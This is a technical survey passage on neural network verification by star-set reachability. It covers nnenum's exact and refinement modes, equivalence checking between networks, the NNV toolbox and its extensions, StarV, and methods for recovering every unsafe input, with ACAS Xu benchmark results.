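Breadth-first search solved every instance of properties 3 and 4 but none of properties 1 and 2, whose input boxes are much larger. Depth-first search solved 34 more instances, all of them violations of property 2. The later changes made the large safe instances feasible.

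The benefit of the zonotope depended on the input box. On network 1-1, it cut the time for property 3 from 116 seconds to 80 but slightly raised the time for property 2, from 159 seconds to 165. A likely reason is that a large box leads to many splits, and the original zonotope ignores all of them. Shrinking corrected this, and its simple version cut the time for property 2 from 128 seconds to 46. For property 3, the simple version saved no time, and the LP version almost doubled the time because its additional LPs took more time than they saved. The LP version would be even less attractive for an image classifier with 784 variable pixels, which would need 1,568 of these LPs after each split.

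A slightly shorter time limit would lower the count of 166, because two of those instances took 597 and 599 seconds of the 600 allowed. The other 14 instances all belong to property 1, and with 12 threads the slowest of them took 408 seconds.

nnenum can use several threads, each with its own waiting list. When a thread runs out of work, the others pass some of their star sets to a shared queue. On safe instances, 12 threads on the laptop's six cores made the search nearly five times as fast. On unsafe instances, the effect depends on which thread reaches a violation first. Network 2-7 took 0.9 seconds instead of 30, but network 3-6 with the same property took 5 seconds instead of 2. In a separate test, the 484,555 paths of network 4-2 took 655 seconds on one laptop thread, or about 1.4 milliseconds per path, and about 15 seconds on an Amazon server with 48 cores.

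Bak and colleagues also ran the original NNV code, written in Matlab, on the same laptop. It solved the same 90 instances as the breadth-first baseline. nnenum's speed relative to NNV increased with the difficulty of the instance. On network 5-7 with property 3, NNV was slightly faster, at 0.6 seconds against 0.8, because nnenum spends about 0.6 seconds starting Python. On network 1-1 with the same property, NNV took 564 seconds and nnenum 12. On property 9, nnenum was about 150 times as fast, although both programs went through the same paths. Part of that speedup comes from using 12 threads and a different programming language, and the rest from algorithmic changes. On a single thread, the algorithmic changes made nnenum about ten times as fast on property 3 with network 1-1.

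NNV's over-approximation, which keeps a single relaxed star set, settled only 68 of the 180 instances. It left about half of the safe instances undecided, along with the 45 unsafe ones, which no over-approximation can settle. The 68 it settled were also easy for exact enumeration. The largest difference in time was 1.2 seconds for the relaxed star set against 3.1 seconds for exact enumeration.

These results all come from ACAS Xu, and the researchers chose their optimisations using the same networks. They acknowledge a risk of overfitting but expect similar behaviour on other small control networks.

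### Over-approximate first, split only when necessary

Exact enumeration is wasteful when the unsafe outputs are far from anything the network produces. The limit in property 1 is 1,500, but on network 1-1 the score for "clear of conflict" is always below 1, so even a crude bound could prove the property. The 2020 method still follows every path to its end.

In his talk, Bak proposed splitting at some undecided neurons and relaxing others, since neither choice is always best. He published the combined method the following year in *nnenum* (2021), using the term "optimized abstraction refinement" in the subtitle. Abstraction here means over-approximation, and refinement means making the over-approximation more precise where it fails.

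The basic procedure first pushes an over-approximation through the network. If the result does not intersect the unsafe set, the property holds. Otherwise, the program splits at an undecided neuron and tries again on both halves. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) describes the 2021 rule as replacing the first over-approximated step with an exact one. In the worst case, the program splits at every undecided neuron, which amounts to exact enumeration, so the method remains complete.

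The example network, with outputs of 3 or more unsafe, shows both the saving and the cost:

- On the whole square, the relaxed star set allows outputs up to 3, so the program splits at the first neuron.
- On the off half, the output is at most $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$, which never exceeds 2 there. This half is safe, and the program does not split it further.
- On the on half, the output can be as high as $x_1 + x_2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$, which reaches 3 at $(1, 1)$. This fails again, so the program splits at the second neuron.
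- Both of the resulting pieces are exact and have outputs of at most 2, so they are safe.

The program proves the property with three final sets instead of four, but it checks five sets for unsafe outputs, while exact enumeration checks only its four final sets.

This mode decides the property without building the full reachable set. In the example, it never computes the two exact pieces of the off half, only an upper bound of 2 on their outputs. If the unsafe outputs had begun at 3.5, the first over-approximation would have been enough, and the program would have established only that all outputs lie between 0 and 3. The verdict is as reliable as that of exact enumeration, but getting the shape of the reachable set or a complete list of unsafe inputs requires turning the over-approximation off.

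The current tool uses over-approximations at several levels of precision. It combines three kinds of zonotope with relaxed star sets, according to Bak's code repository for the tool, *nnenum*. Where a relaxed star set uses a triangle, a zonotope has to use a looser parallelogram, which in the example network usually allows outputs from −1 to 3 instead of 0 to 3. But the zonotope takes less computation because it needs no LPs. nnenum can also attack the network with standard methods for finding adversarial examples, which may reveal a violation before the search through the splits does.

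The version that Bak entered in the 2020 verification competition solved each ACAS Xu instance in under ten seconds. The exact mode had taken up to 408 seconds on the laptop, but the machines were different, so the times are not directly comparable.

### When refinement is slower than enumeration

Over-approximating first doesn't always save time. Bak (2021) found that relaxing everything and then refining from the first layer onwards can be slower than exact enumeration. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) found the same slowdown on some of their benchmarks and an improvement on others, and analysed why.

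One reason is that errors accumulate. Each relaxed neuron widens the ranges in later layers, so more neurons appear undecided and the program relaxes those as well. Bak calls this an error snowball. Teuber and colleagues call the resulting unnecessary splits "ghost splits", because an exact computation would never encounter them. Only the first undecided neuron is certain to need a split, since the program has relaxed nothing before it. This supports the rule of splitting that neuron first, even if splitting a later one might do more to determine whether the property holds.

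The other reason is the cost of failed attempts. Exact enumeration checks only the finished pieces, but refinement also checks every intermediate set on which the over-approximation fails. Let $|P|$ be the number of pieces, and let $|P^*|$ be the number of sets that remain if the program stops splitting wherever an over-approximation is good enough. If $t_c$ is the time for one check and $t_d$ the time to take a set to its next split, the two costs are roughly

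$$|P|\,(t_c + 2t_d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad |P^*|\,(2t_c + 2t_d).$$

The first is the time exact enumeration takes, and the second is the time refinement takes, excluding the computation of the over-approximations. If a check takes as long as a step between splits, refinement saves time only when it removes at least a quarter of the pieces. It removes many pieces when the unsafe outputs are far from the reachable set, but few when they are close.

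Teuber and colleagues suggest starting with exact splits and switching to over-approximation deeper in the network, but predicting where to switch is difficult. Link instead traced each false counterexample back to the relaxed neuron that introduced it, so that the program could refine that neuron rather than the first one.

### Later additions

Two later changes reduce the computation needed for individual steps. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that nnenum added a form of over-approximation that keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, as DeepPoly and CROWN do. A zonotope gains a coefficient for every neuron it relaxes, whereas the two linear bounds can remain functions of the original inputs. The 2023 version can also use Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, instead of the free solver GLPK.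 In the 2025 description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, support for linear bounds is still preliminary, Gurobi is still optional, and nnenum still runs on CPUs without a GPU.

nnenum now also handles convolutional layers and other linear layers. For an affine layer, the program can find the new star set by running the layer's ordinary code on the centre and the basis vectors, once it has accounted for the biases. It therefore doesn't have to write a convolution out as an enormous weight matrix. The team entered nnenum for six benchmarks in 2023 and twelve in 2025.

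### Checking that two networks agree

Path enumeration can also compare two networks, such as a large network and a compressed version of it. Teuber and colleagues built a program for this, NNEquiv, from parts of the nnenum code. They call two networks $\varepsilon$-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ for every input in a given set. A weaker condition, top-1 equivalence, requires only that both networks score the same output highest. Teuber and colleagues proved that finding an input that breaks $\varepsilon$-equivalence is NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network.

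The comparison relies on the fact that a star set's coefficients still represent the original input. NNEquiv first pushes the input set through one network. Each final star set, with centre $c_R$ and basis matrix $V_R$, covers one linear region. The program then restricts the original input set to that region and pushes it through the other network, which may split it further. For each final region, it now has both networks as affine functions of the same coefficients, and their difference is

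$$(c_R - c_T) + (V_R - V_T)\,\alpha.$$

Here $c_T$ and $V_T$ belong to the second network. A zonotope gives a quick bound on this difference, and if that bound isn't tight enough, LPs find the exact maximum. Comparing the two complete reachable sets would not work, because two networks can have the same reachable set and still give different outputs for the same input.

For instance, one might try to replace the example network with $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which has a single neuron. Both networks have the reachable set $[0, 2]$. The example network divides the input square into four triangles. The replacement's neuron switches along the line $x_1 = 0$, which cuts two of the triangles and makes six regions. The networks agree wherever the example network's neurons are both on or both off. In the other regions they differ by at most 1, which happens at the inputs $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$,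 so they are $\varepsilon$-equivalent for any $\varepsilon$ greater than 1, but not for $\varepsilon = 1$.

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues tested several versions on nine pairs of networks, using one thread per run on a machine with AMD EPYC 7281 processors. Four pairs were based on ACAS Xu, and five classified 64-pixel images of digits. Teuber and colleagues chose input sets that were hard for exact enumeration, so the comparison favours the other versions.

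| Version | Total time for the nine pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact enumeration with zonotopes | 54,390 seconds |
| Over-approximate, then split at the first undecided neuron | 2,489 seconds |
| The same, with smaller LPs | 1,631 seconds |
| The same, with a prediction of how far to split | 1,553 seconds |
| Perfect choice of how far to split, known in advance | 635 seconds |

Each relaxed neuron adds a coefficient, so the inequality from a later split involves more than the original five inputs. NNEquiv keeps the LPs smaller by replacing the added terms with their lowest possible total, which it calculates from the zonotope. The resulting inequality is looser but involves only the original inputs.

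The prediction assumes that each path needs one split fewer than the path before it, because neighbouring paths tend to need similar numbers of splits. A more cautious rule, based on the largest number of splits needed so far, took 19,191 seconds. The last row of the table indicates how much time a better prediction could still save, but its method is unusable in practice because it requires the answers in advance.

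Teuber and colleagues also compared NNEquiv with MILPEquiv, which encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program. NNEquiv proved all four ACAS Xu pairs equivalent in 85 to 327 seconds each, while MILPEquiv exceeded the three-hour limit on three of them. MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five image pairs. The researchers suspect that the LPs in NNEquiv take longer to solve as the number of inputs rises from 5 to 64. On 900 small input sets with known disagreements, NNEquiv found a disagreement in 890 within two minutes each, and MILPEquiv in 305.

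Exact splitting works poorly for comparing a network with a copy that stores the same weights with fewer digits, a common form of compression. Corresponding neurons in the two networks switch along almost the same hyperplane, and the cuts leave extremely thin regions between them that an LP solver can mishandle. For such pairs, Teuber and colleagues recommend ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff, which use interval methods to bound the difference between the networks directly. When they instead retrained an ACAS Xu network, changing its weights substantially, ReluDiff was slower than NNEquiv and timed out for small values of $\varepsilon$.

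## What does the NNV toolbox compute, and which of its results are exact?

NNV (for "neural network verification") is a Matlab toolbox from the same line of research as nnenum. It accepts many more kinds of network than nnenum does, but for many of them it can only compute over-approximations. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV* that they chose Matlab partly because control engineers already use it.

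The toolbox has two parts. The computation engine reads the network and pushes a set of inputs through it, layer by layer. The analyzer then plots the resulting set, checks it for unsafe outputs and, if necessary, runs individual inputs to look for a counterexample.

Version 1.0 (2020) handled fully connected networks, convolutional networks for images, and networks that control a physical system. Version 2.0 (2023) added recurrent networks, which process sequences, and segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. It also added neural ODEs, in which a differential equation replaces a stack of layers. NNV3 followed in September 2026 with new kinds of star set for videos, graphs and uncertain weights, and a mode that gives probabilities instead of proofs (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't yet handle attention layers, so it can't verify transformers.

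### Three kinds of result

A final set is exact only if every step that produced it was exact. Affine layers are always exact, because they map each star set to exactly one new star set. At a ReLU or max-pooling layer, the user chooses between splitting, which is exact, and relaxing, which keeps a single larger set. Relaxing even one neuron can make the final set an over-approximation.

For sigmoid and tanh neurons, NNV can only over-approximate the reachable set. These functions generally map polytopes to curved sets, which no finite union of polytopes can equal.

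| Result | Where NNV produces it | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | fully connected, convolutional, average-pooling and batch-normalisation layers; ReLU and max-pooling with splitting; linear plants in discrete time | safe, or unsafe with all the violating inputs |
| Over-approximate | sigmoid and tanh; ReLU and max-pooling without splitting; nonlinear plants; most analyses of large networks | safe or unknown; unsafe only if a test run finds a violation |
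| Probabilistic | the conformal mode of NNV3, for any network that a computer can run on sample inputs | safe with a stated probability and confidence |

### ImageStar and max-pooling

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are images. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues give the example of a 4 × 4 greyscale image in which one pixel can change by up to 2 in either direction. The centre is the original image, and the single basis image is zero except for a 1 at that pixel. Each possible image is the centre plus $\alpha$ times the basis image, with $\alpha$ between −2 and 2.

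Like nnenum, NNV can run a convolutional layer's ordinary code on the images because they keep their original shape. It applies the bias only to the centre. Average pooling works the same way, since an average is linear. Batch normalisation is also affine after training, because it then subtracts and divides by fixed numbers.

Max-pooling replaces each small window of pixels with its largest value, and the largest pixel can change from one image in the set to another. In the example, one 2 × 2 window contains the values $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0. The first is the largest when $\alpha \ge -1$, and the second when $\alpha \le -1$. NNV therefore splits the ImageStar in two:

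- with the added inequality $\alpha \ge -1$, the window's output is $4 + \alpha$, which ranges from 3 to 6;
- with the added inequality $\alpha \le -1$, the output is always 3.

The other three windows each have one pixel that is always the largest, so they cause no split. In the worst case, every pixel in every window can be the largest, and the number of ImageStars is the number of pixels per window raised to the number of windows. A layer with 2 × 2 windows and a single 14 × 14 output channel could produce up to $4^{196}$ ImageStars, or about $10^{118}$.

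The over-approximation replaces the window's output with a new coefficient $\beta$ and adds the constraints $\beta \ge 4 + \alpha$, $\beta \ge 3$ and $\beta \le 6$. These constraints are looser than the triangle for a ReLU neuron. At $\alpha = -2$, the true output is 3, but they allow any $\beta$ from 3 to 6. If we wrote the same maximum as $3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + \alpha)$, the triangle would give the upper limit $\beta \le 3 + \tfrac{3}{4}(\alpha + 2)$, which is exactly 3 at $\alpha = -2$.

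Finding the candidates for each maximum is also slow. For an ImageStar of size 224 × 224 × 32, Tran and colleagues estimate that computing every pixel's exact range would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per LP. Like nnenum, NNV therefore first estimates the ranges from the limits on the coefficients, then solves LPs only for the pixels that remain candidates. Version 1.0 uses the same shortcut for ReLU neurons.

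With ImageStars, NNV ran its exact analysis on VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each. Each input set was a line segment covering only one or two ten-millionths of the distance between a photograph of a bell pepper and an altered version that fools the network. Such a segment needs just one coefficient, however many pixels the photograph has.

The exact analysis proved VGG16 correct on all 12 segments and VGG19 correct on eight, and it found violations on VGG19's other four. The over-approximation proved the same 20 cases correct and returned "unknown" for the four violations. As with the smaller image classifiers, this success depended on the input sets being tiny.

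### Videos, weights and graphs

Every star set in NNV3 has a centre, a list of basis elements and linear inequalities on the coefficients. The types of star set differ in what kind of object the centre and basis elements are. In a VolumeStar, they are whole videos or three-dimensional scans. NNV3 tested VolumeStars on a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, where every pixel could change by up to 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255. It proved seven of ten videos safe at each limit, and the other three stayed undecided because of over-approximation.

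ModelStar covers uncertainty in the network's weights. Such uncertainty arises, for example, when a manufacturer stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose the input $x$ is fixed and each uncertain weight can move by an amount $\beta_j$. If $E_j$ is the matrix with a 1 in that weight's position and zeros elsewhere, the layer computes

$$\Bigl(W + \sum_j \beta_j E_j\Bigr)x + b = (Wx + b) + \sum_j \beta_j\,(E_j x).$$

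The right-hand side is a star set with coefficients $\beta_j$, so the result for this layer is exact. If the input also varies, or an earlier layer has uncertain weights, the formula contains products of two unknowns. The points of a star set depend linearly on its coefficients, so a star set can't represent such products in general, and NNV3 has to over-approximate. ModelStar is therefore exact only for one perturbed layer and a single input, and only up to the output of that layer. A later relaxed ReLU makes the final set an over-approximation.

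Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. Storing weights in 8 bits changes each one by at most about 0.2% of the layer's weight range. With errors of that size in one layer, ModelStar proved the classification of 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 may also be safe. Each uncertain weight can add a coefficient, so wide layers make the LPs slow. ModelStar also doesn't model the rounding when the device calculates with fewer digits.

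GraphStar handles graph neural networks, which work on data such as a power grid. In each layer, a node combines its own values with those of its neighbours. This step, called message passing, is affine in the networks GraphStar supports, so its result is exact. GraphStar over-approximates the ReLU neurons. Splitting is possible in principle, but the ReLU is applied at every node, so a large graph could produce a huge number of pieces. The demonstration checked whether predicted voltages in a standard power grid model with 24 connection points stay within limits when the power at each point is uncertain.

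NNV3 can also check fairness by testing whether a network's prediction for a person stays the same when a sensitive attribute such as sex changes, and optionally when the other values change slightly too. On census data, it certified a network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons for 89% of people when only the sensitive attribute changed. When the other values could also vary by 0.1, the share fell to 22%.

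### Probabilities from sampling

For networks too large for any set-based analysis, NNV3 has a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method that turns errors measured on random samples into a guarantee about new samples. This mode first searches random inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it trains a simpler model to imitate the network and measures the difference between the two on new random inputs. It then passes the input set through the simpler model and enlarges the resulting set to allow for the measured error. The final result is an ordinary star set, which the usual code can check for unsafe outputs.

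The guarantee has two levels. In the published test, there is at least 99.9% confidence that the set covers the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. This required 9,230 sample inputs. That number is exactly right if the error limit is the second-largest error in the batch. The limit covers too few inputs only if at most one of the samples falls among the worst 0.1%, and the probability of this is

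$$0.999^{9230} + 9230 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9229} \approx 0.001.$$

The set can leave out reachable outputs, so it is neither exact nor an over-approximation. If fewer than one input in a thousand is unsafe, the mode can miss all of them and still meet its guarantee. It also offers little protection against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately rather than drawing them from the sampling distribution. Tumlin and colleagues ran it on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in images, and reported that three properties, chosen at random from 72, held. NNV3 labels these results "UNSAT", the same word it uses for a proof, so users have to check which mode produced a verdict.

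### A network that controls a plant

A network often serves as a controller. At regular intervals it reads the state $x$ of a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and sets a control value $u$, such as an acceleration. If the plant is linear, its next state is $Ax + Bu$. On one piece, the state is $c_x + V_x\alpha$ and the network's output is $c_u + V_u\alpha$, with the same coefficients in both. The next state is therefore

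$$(Ac_x + Bc_u) + (AV_x + BV_u)\,\alpha,$$

which is again a star set with the same predicate. The shared coefficients keep each state linked to the control value that the network chooses for it.

Without this link, the computed set can keep growing even when the exact set does not. For example, let the next state be $x + u$ with $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and start with $x$ between −1 and 1. The controller moves every positive state to 0, so the exact next set is the interval from −1 to 0, and it stays the same after that. A method that stores the states and control values separately has only $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −1 and 0. It computes the interval from −2 to 1, then from −3 to 1 after another step. Tran and colleagues report that the polytope method produces this kind of growth and that star sets avoid it.

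However, the number of exact star sets can grow quickly, because the network can split every set again at each time step. If each set split in two every time, 50 steps would produce about $10^{15}$ sets. NNV's over-approximate method instead encloses all the sets at each time step in one box. The exact results also apply only to a linear model in discrete time, so they cover the sampled instants but not the motion between them. For a nonlinear plant, NNV uses another toolbox, CORA, to enclose the motion in zonotopes.

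The 2020 test case is a cruise control system whose neural network has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons and sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. With a linear model of the cars, NNV's over-approximation proved the system safe when the car ahead started at 27 to 30 metres per second, and NNV found violations when it started at 24 to 27. With a small friction term added to the model, the system was unsafe at all these speeds. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained to control the frictionless model. Any proof about a control system similarly depends on the plant model.

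Recent work on control loops relies mainly on over-approximation. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition with 12 such control problems. Four tools took part:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor polynomials for the plant, and splits the set of starting states if the result is too loose.
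- immrax uses intervals and polytopes.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor polynomials for the plant.

NNV had taken part in earlier years but was not among the four. Most of the problems have nonlinear plants, which exact star sets cannot handle. One exception is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses ReLU networks with three inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and its aircraft move by linear equations in one-second steps, so an exact analysis should be possible in principle.

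The competition also includes a cruise control problem with the same network size and friction coefficient as in 2020. CORA proved it safe, but this doesn't contradict NNV's earlier result, because the car ahead brakes less sharply and starts farther away than in 2020.

### Combining the modes

Because its exact mode can be slow, NNV gives users a sequence of faster analyses to try first. In version 1.0, the over-approximate methods prove safety if the over-approximated reachable set does not overlap the unsafe set. If the sets overlap, NNV runs the network or control system on random inputs (1,000 in the cruise control test). It reports "unsafe" if any of these runs violates the property and "unknown" otherwise.

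A user who needs a definite answer can run the modes in order from least to most computation: random sampling, a coarse relaxed set, a tighter relaxed set, and exact splitting. Sampling can end the analysis early because a single violation proves the network unsafe. If outputs of 3 or more are unsafe in the example network, sampling finds no violation and the relaxed star set reaches exactly 3, so it cannot rule one out and the user needs the exact analysis. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, about 14% of the input square is unsafe, and a few dozen random samples would almost certainly find a violation.

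Tumlin and colleagues compared three of the modes on 20 ACAS Xu instances for each of properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 15 minutes per instance. NNV calls the relaxed star set "approx-star". The "relax-star-range-50" setting is faster but less precise. Each cell gives the count for property 3, then property 4.

| Mode | Proved safe | Violation found | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
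| Coarser relaxed star set | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 17, 17 | 0, 0 |
| Relaxed star set | 10, 9 | 3, 3 | 7, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Exact | 8, 9 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 8 |

On property 3, the relaxed star set proved more instances than the exact mode because the exact mode timed out on nine. The relaxed analysis took under a second on average, so running it first saves time, and it can also settle cases that the exact mode doesn't finish. The coarser setting settled only three instances per property, so it adds little here.

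The timeouts are surprising because in 2020 the exact mode finished all 45 networks on both properties, using four cores of an older desktop computer. The 2026 runs may have used fewer cores. In the 2020 test, the relaxed star set verified 29 of the 42 safe networks for property 3 and 32 of 42 for property 4, while zonotopes verified only two for property 3 and one for property 4.

### StarV

Tran, Choi and colleagues, some of whom helped develop star sets, also built *StarV*, a separate Python tool that addresses NNV's high memory use on large image networks and its lack of exact probabilities.

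An ImageStar stores a complete image for every coefficient, even if most of its pixels are zero. StarV's SparseImageStar stores only the nonzero entries. For a set of images in which 20 pixels could change, verifying VGG16 used up to 39 megabytes of memory with a SparseImageStar and up to 590 with an ordinary ImageStar. With 200 to 3,000 variable pixels, NNV ran out of memory on all four test cases, and StarV verified all four. The permitted change was only a thousandth of a brightness level. These results are also over-approximate, since the final set for 200 variable pixels had 358 coefficients and exact splitting would not have added any.

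StarV's other addition, the ProbStar, gives the coefficients a normal distribution truncated at the limits of the input set. Exact splitting divides the inputs into pieces, and the total probability of the unsafe parts is the probability of a violation. Unlike the conformal mode, this method uses no random samples of the input set, but it requires the user to know how the inputs are distributed.

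On ACAS Xu network 1-6 with property 2, StarV followed 376,352 pieces and calculated a violation probability of about 9 in a million. Ten million random samples gave an estimate of 0.4 in a million. The calculated probability implies about 90 violations among those samples, but the estimate corresponds to four, a gap far too large to be chance. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they measure different things. An exact list of pieces doesn't guarantee an exact probability, because computing the probability of each piece generally requires numerical integration.

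StarV can save time by dropping pieces whose probability falls below a threshold. For the same network, this left 4,874 pieces and cut the time from 21 minutes to 4. The result was only a range, from about 4 in a million to 5%, because any dropped piece might be unsafe.

### Other piecewise linear activations

Antal and colleagues apply exact splitting to hard tanh as well as the leaky ReLU. Hard tanh leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets lower values to −1 and higher values to 1, so neuron $i$ can split a set into three parts. In the two outer parts, the program sets the $i$-th entry of the centre to −1 or 1 and the $i$-th row of $V$ to zero. Hard sigmoid also has three parts, and the unit step has two.

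When a ReLU neuron's input $z$ lacks a lower limit $l$ or an upper limit $u$, only the relaxed method has to change, because the upper side of its triangle depends on both limits. That side becomes the line $z - l$ if only the upper limit is missing, and the constant $u$ if only the lower limit is missing. If both are missing, the neuron's output has no upper bound.

Binary networks use the sign function, which returns 1 for inputs of zero or more and −1 for negative inputs. They suit small devices because they need little floating-point arithmetic. *Verifying Binary Neural Networks on Continuous Input Space using Star Reachability* (Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added support for them to NNV. NNV splits a set as it does for a ReLU, but the neuron's coordinate becomes constant in both halves.

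After a complete layer of sign neurons, every row of $V$ is zero, so each piece shrinks to a single point. Later layers can move that point but can't split it, so the first sign layer determines the number of pieces. The predicate still describes the region of inputs that leads to each point, so NNV can recover all the inputs that violate a property.

The sign function jumps at zero, so the two sides of a sign split give different outputs there, 1 and −1, while both sides of a ReLU split give the same output. The negative side of a sign split needs $z < 0$, but LP solvers normally work with $z \le 0$. If the only inputs on that side have $z = 0$, a program that uses $z \le 0$ can include an output that the network never produces.

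The over-approximation replaces the two possible values of an undecided neuron with the interval from −1 to 1. This is much looser than the triangle for a ReLU, because the interval doesn't depend on the neuron's input. In the 2023 experiments, NNV was slower than EEVBNN, a tool that translates binary networks into logic problems. But NNV's proofs also cover the input values that EEVBNN's proofs miss by first rounding the inputs to a finite grid.

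## How can every unsafe input be recovered?

The unsafe input set is the set of all inputs in $\mathcal{X}$ with unsafe outputs. An engineer can use it to see whether a fault affects a tiny corner of the input set or a tenth of it. A single counterexample isn't enough for this, although Tran and colleagues point out that random simulation often finds one quickly. Exact star sets make the unsafe input set easy to compute because their coefficients still describe the original inputs.

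### Reading the coefficients as inputs

Suppose the input set is a star set with centre $c_0$ and basis matrix $V_0$, so each input is $x = c_0 + V_0\alpha$. At the end of one path, the program has a star set with centre $c$, basis matrix $V$ and predicate $C\alpha \le d$. The coefficients that satisfy this predicate belong to the inputs that follow the path, and their outputs are $c + V\alpha$. If the unsafe set is the polytope $Hy \le g$, such an output is unsafe exactly when

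$$(HV)\,\alpha \le g - Hc.$$

The program already adds these rows to the predicate when it checks the path for safety. The theorem of Tran and colleagues is that the network is safe if and only if the extended predicate has no solution on any path. Otherwise, the unsafe input set is the union, over all paths, of the sets

$$\{\, c_0 + V_0\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\; (HV)\alpha \le g - Hc \,\}.$$

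The union contains every unsafe input, because every input follows some path, and only unsafe inputs, because each $\alpha$ fixes both an input and its output. If the unsafe set consists of several polytopes, the program repeats the step for each one.

A polytope that describes only the outputs doesn't record which inputs produced them. In the example network, three of the four paths produce the interval from 0 to 2, so a program that stored each piece as $0 \le y \le 2$ would have three identical entries, with no way to tell which triangle of inputs each came from. It would also need to store each piece's linear region and affine map, both of which a star set contains. The facet-vertex method keeps the link between inputs and outputs by storing each corner of the input region with its image.

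Suppose outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe in the example network. The input star set has $c_0 = 0$ and the identity matrix as $V_0$, so the coefficients are $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| First neuron, second neuron | Added condition | Corners of the unsafe inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | $2x_1 \ge 1.5$ | (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.75, −0.75) | 0.4375 |
| on, off | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ | (0.5, 1), (1, 1), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.0625 |
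| off, on | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1.5$ | (0.5, −1), (1, −1), (0.75, −0.75) | 0.0625 |
| off, off | $0 \ge 1.5$ | none | 0 |

The quadrilateral and the two triangles have a total area of 0.5625. The input square has an area of 4, so 14.06% of the inputs are unsafe. Together the three parts form a bracket along the right-hand side of the square. This shape isn't convex, because the inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are both unsafe but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0), is safe, with an output of only 1.

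Tran and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on ACAS Xu network 2-8. They kept the inputs of property 3 but made up a different condition, which forbids a score of at least 15.8 for "clear of conflict" together with a score of at most 15.09 for "strong right". Of the 421 star sets in the reachable set, 60 contained unsafe outputs, and building the unsafe input set from them took 0.99 seconds. That time doesn't include computing the reachable set, which had taken 31 seconds on 90 cores for the original property and could be reused because the inputs were the same. Although one in seven star sets contained unsafe outputs, the proportion of unsafe inputs may be quite different because linear regions vary in size.

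To recover every unsafe input, the program has to continue after the first violation and check every remaining path. It therefore can't use the early stopping that makes depth-first search so fast on unsafe networks. On ACAS Xu property 7, nnenum stopped at the first violation it found, so finding all the unsafe inputs could take far longer.

### Working backwards from the unsafe outputs

In 2019, Tran and colleagues believed that only their approach could construct the complete set of unsafe inputs. A year later, Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, computed the same kind of set by working backward from the outputs. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. Their method finds the preimage of the unsafe outputs through the last layer, then through the layer before that, and so on back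 to the inputs.

Halfspace descriptions work well in this direction. A point $z$ satisfies $A(Wz + b) \le d$ exactly when

$$AWz \le d - Ab,$$

so a program gets the preimage of an affine layer by substitution. It needs no elimination, even if $W$ merges points. For a ReLU layer, the program considers each on/off combination separately. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of one combination, the preimage consists of the points with $ADz \le d$ whose coordinates are at least zero where a neuron is on and at most zero where it is off.

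In the example network, the unsafe condition before the output layer is that the two neurons' values add up to at least 1.5. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the neurons' inputs. The ReLU layer turns the condition into three sets:

- $z_1 + z_2 \ge 1.5$, with both inputs at least zero
- $z_1 \ge 1.5$, with $z_2 \le 0$
- $z_2 \ge 1.5$, with $z_1 \le 0$

The combination with both neurons off is impossible because it would require $0 \ge 1.5$. Substituting $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and then intersecting with the input square gives the same quadrilateral and two triangles as before.

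The method's drawback is that it uses the input set only at the end. A forward computation drops a combination as soon as no input in $\mathcal{X}$ produces it. A program going backwards through the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network might have to keep a large share of the $2^{50}$ combinations, because for each one some list of 50 neuron inputs leads to an unsafe output. The five network inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of those lists, but the program can't identify which ones until it has gone through the earlier layers. Running the network forwards first would give limits on each neuron and rule out many combinations early. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) discusses using forward and backward computation together in this way.

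Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage is roughly as hard as verifying a property. In a small example, they trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to give collision-avoidance advice, fixing the angle between the two aircraft so that only two inputs remained. The network agreed with the original lookup table about 96% of the time. They then computed the exact preimage of each of the five advisories.

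### Walking from one region to the next

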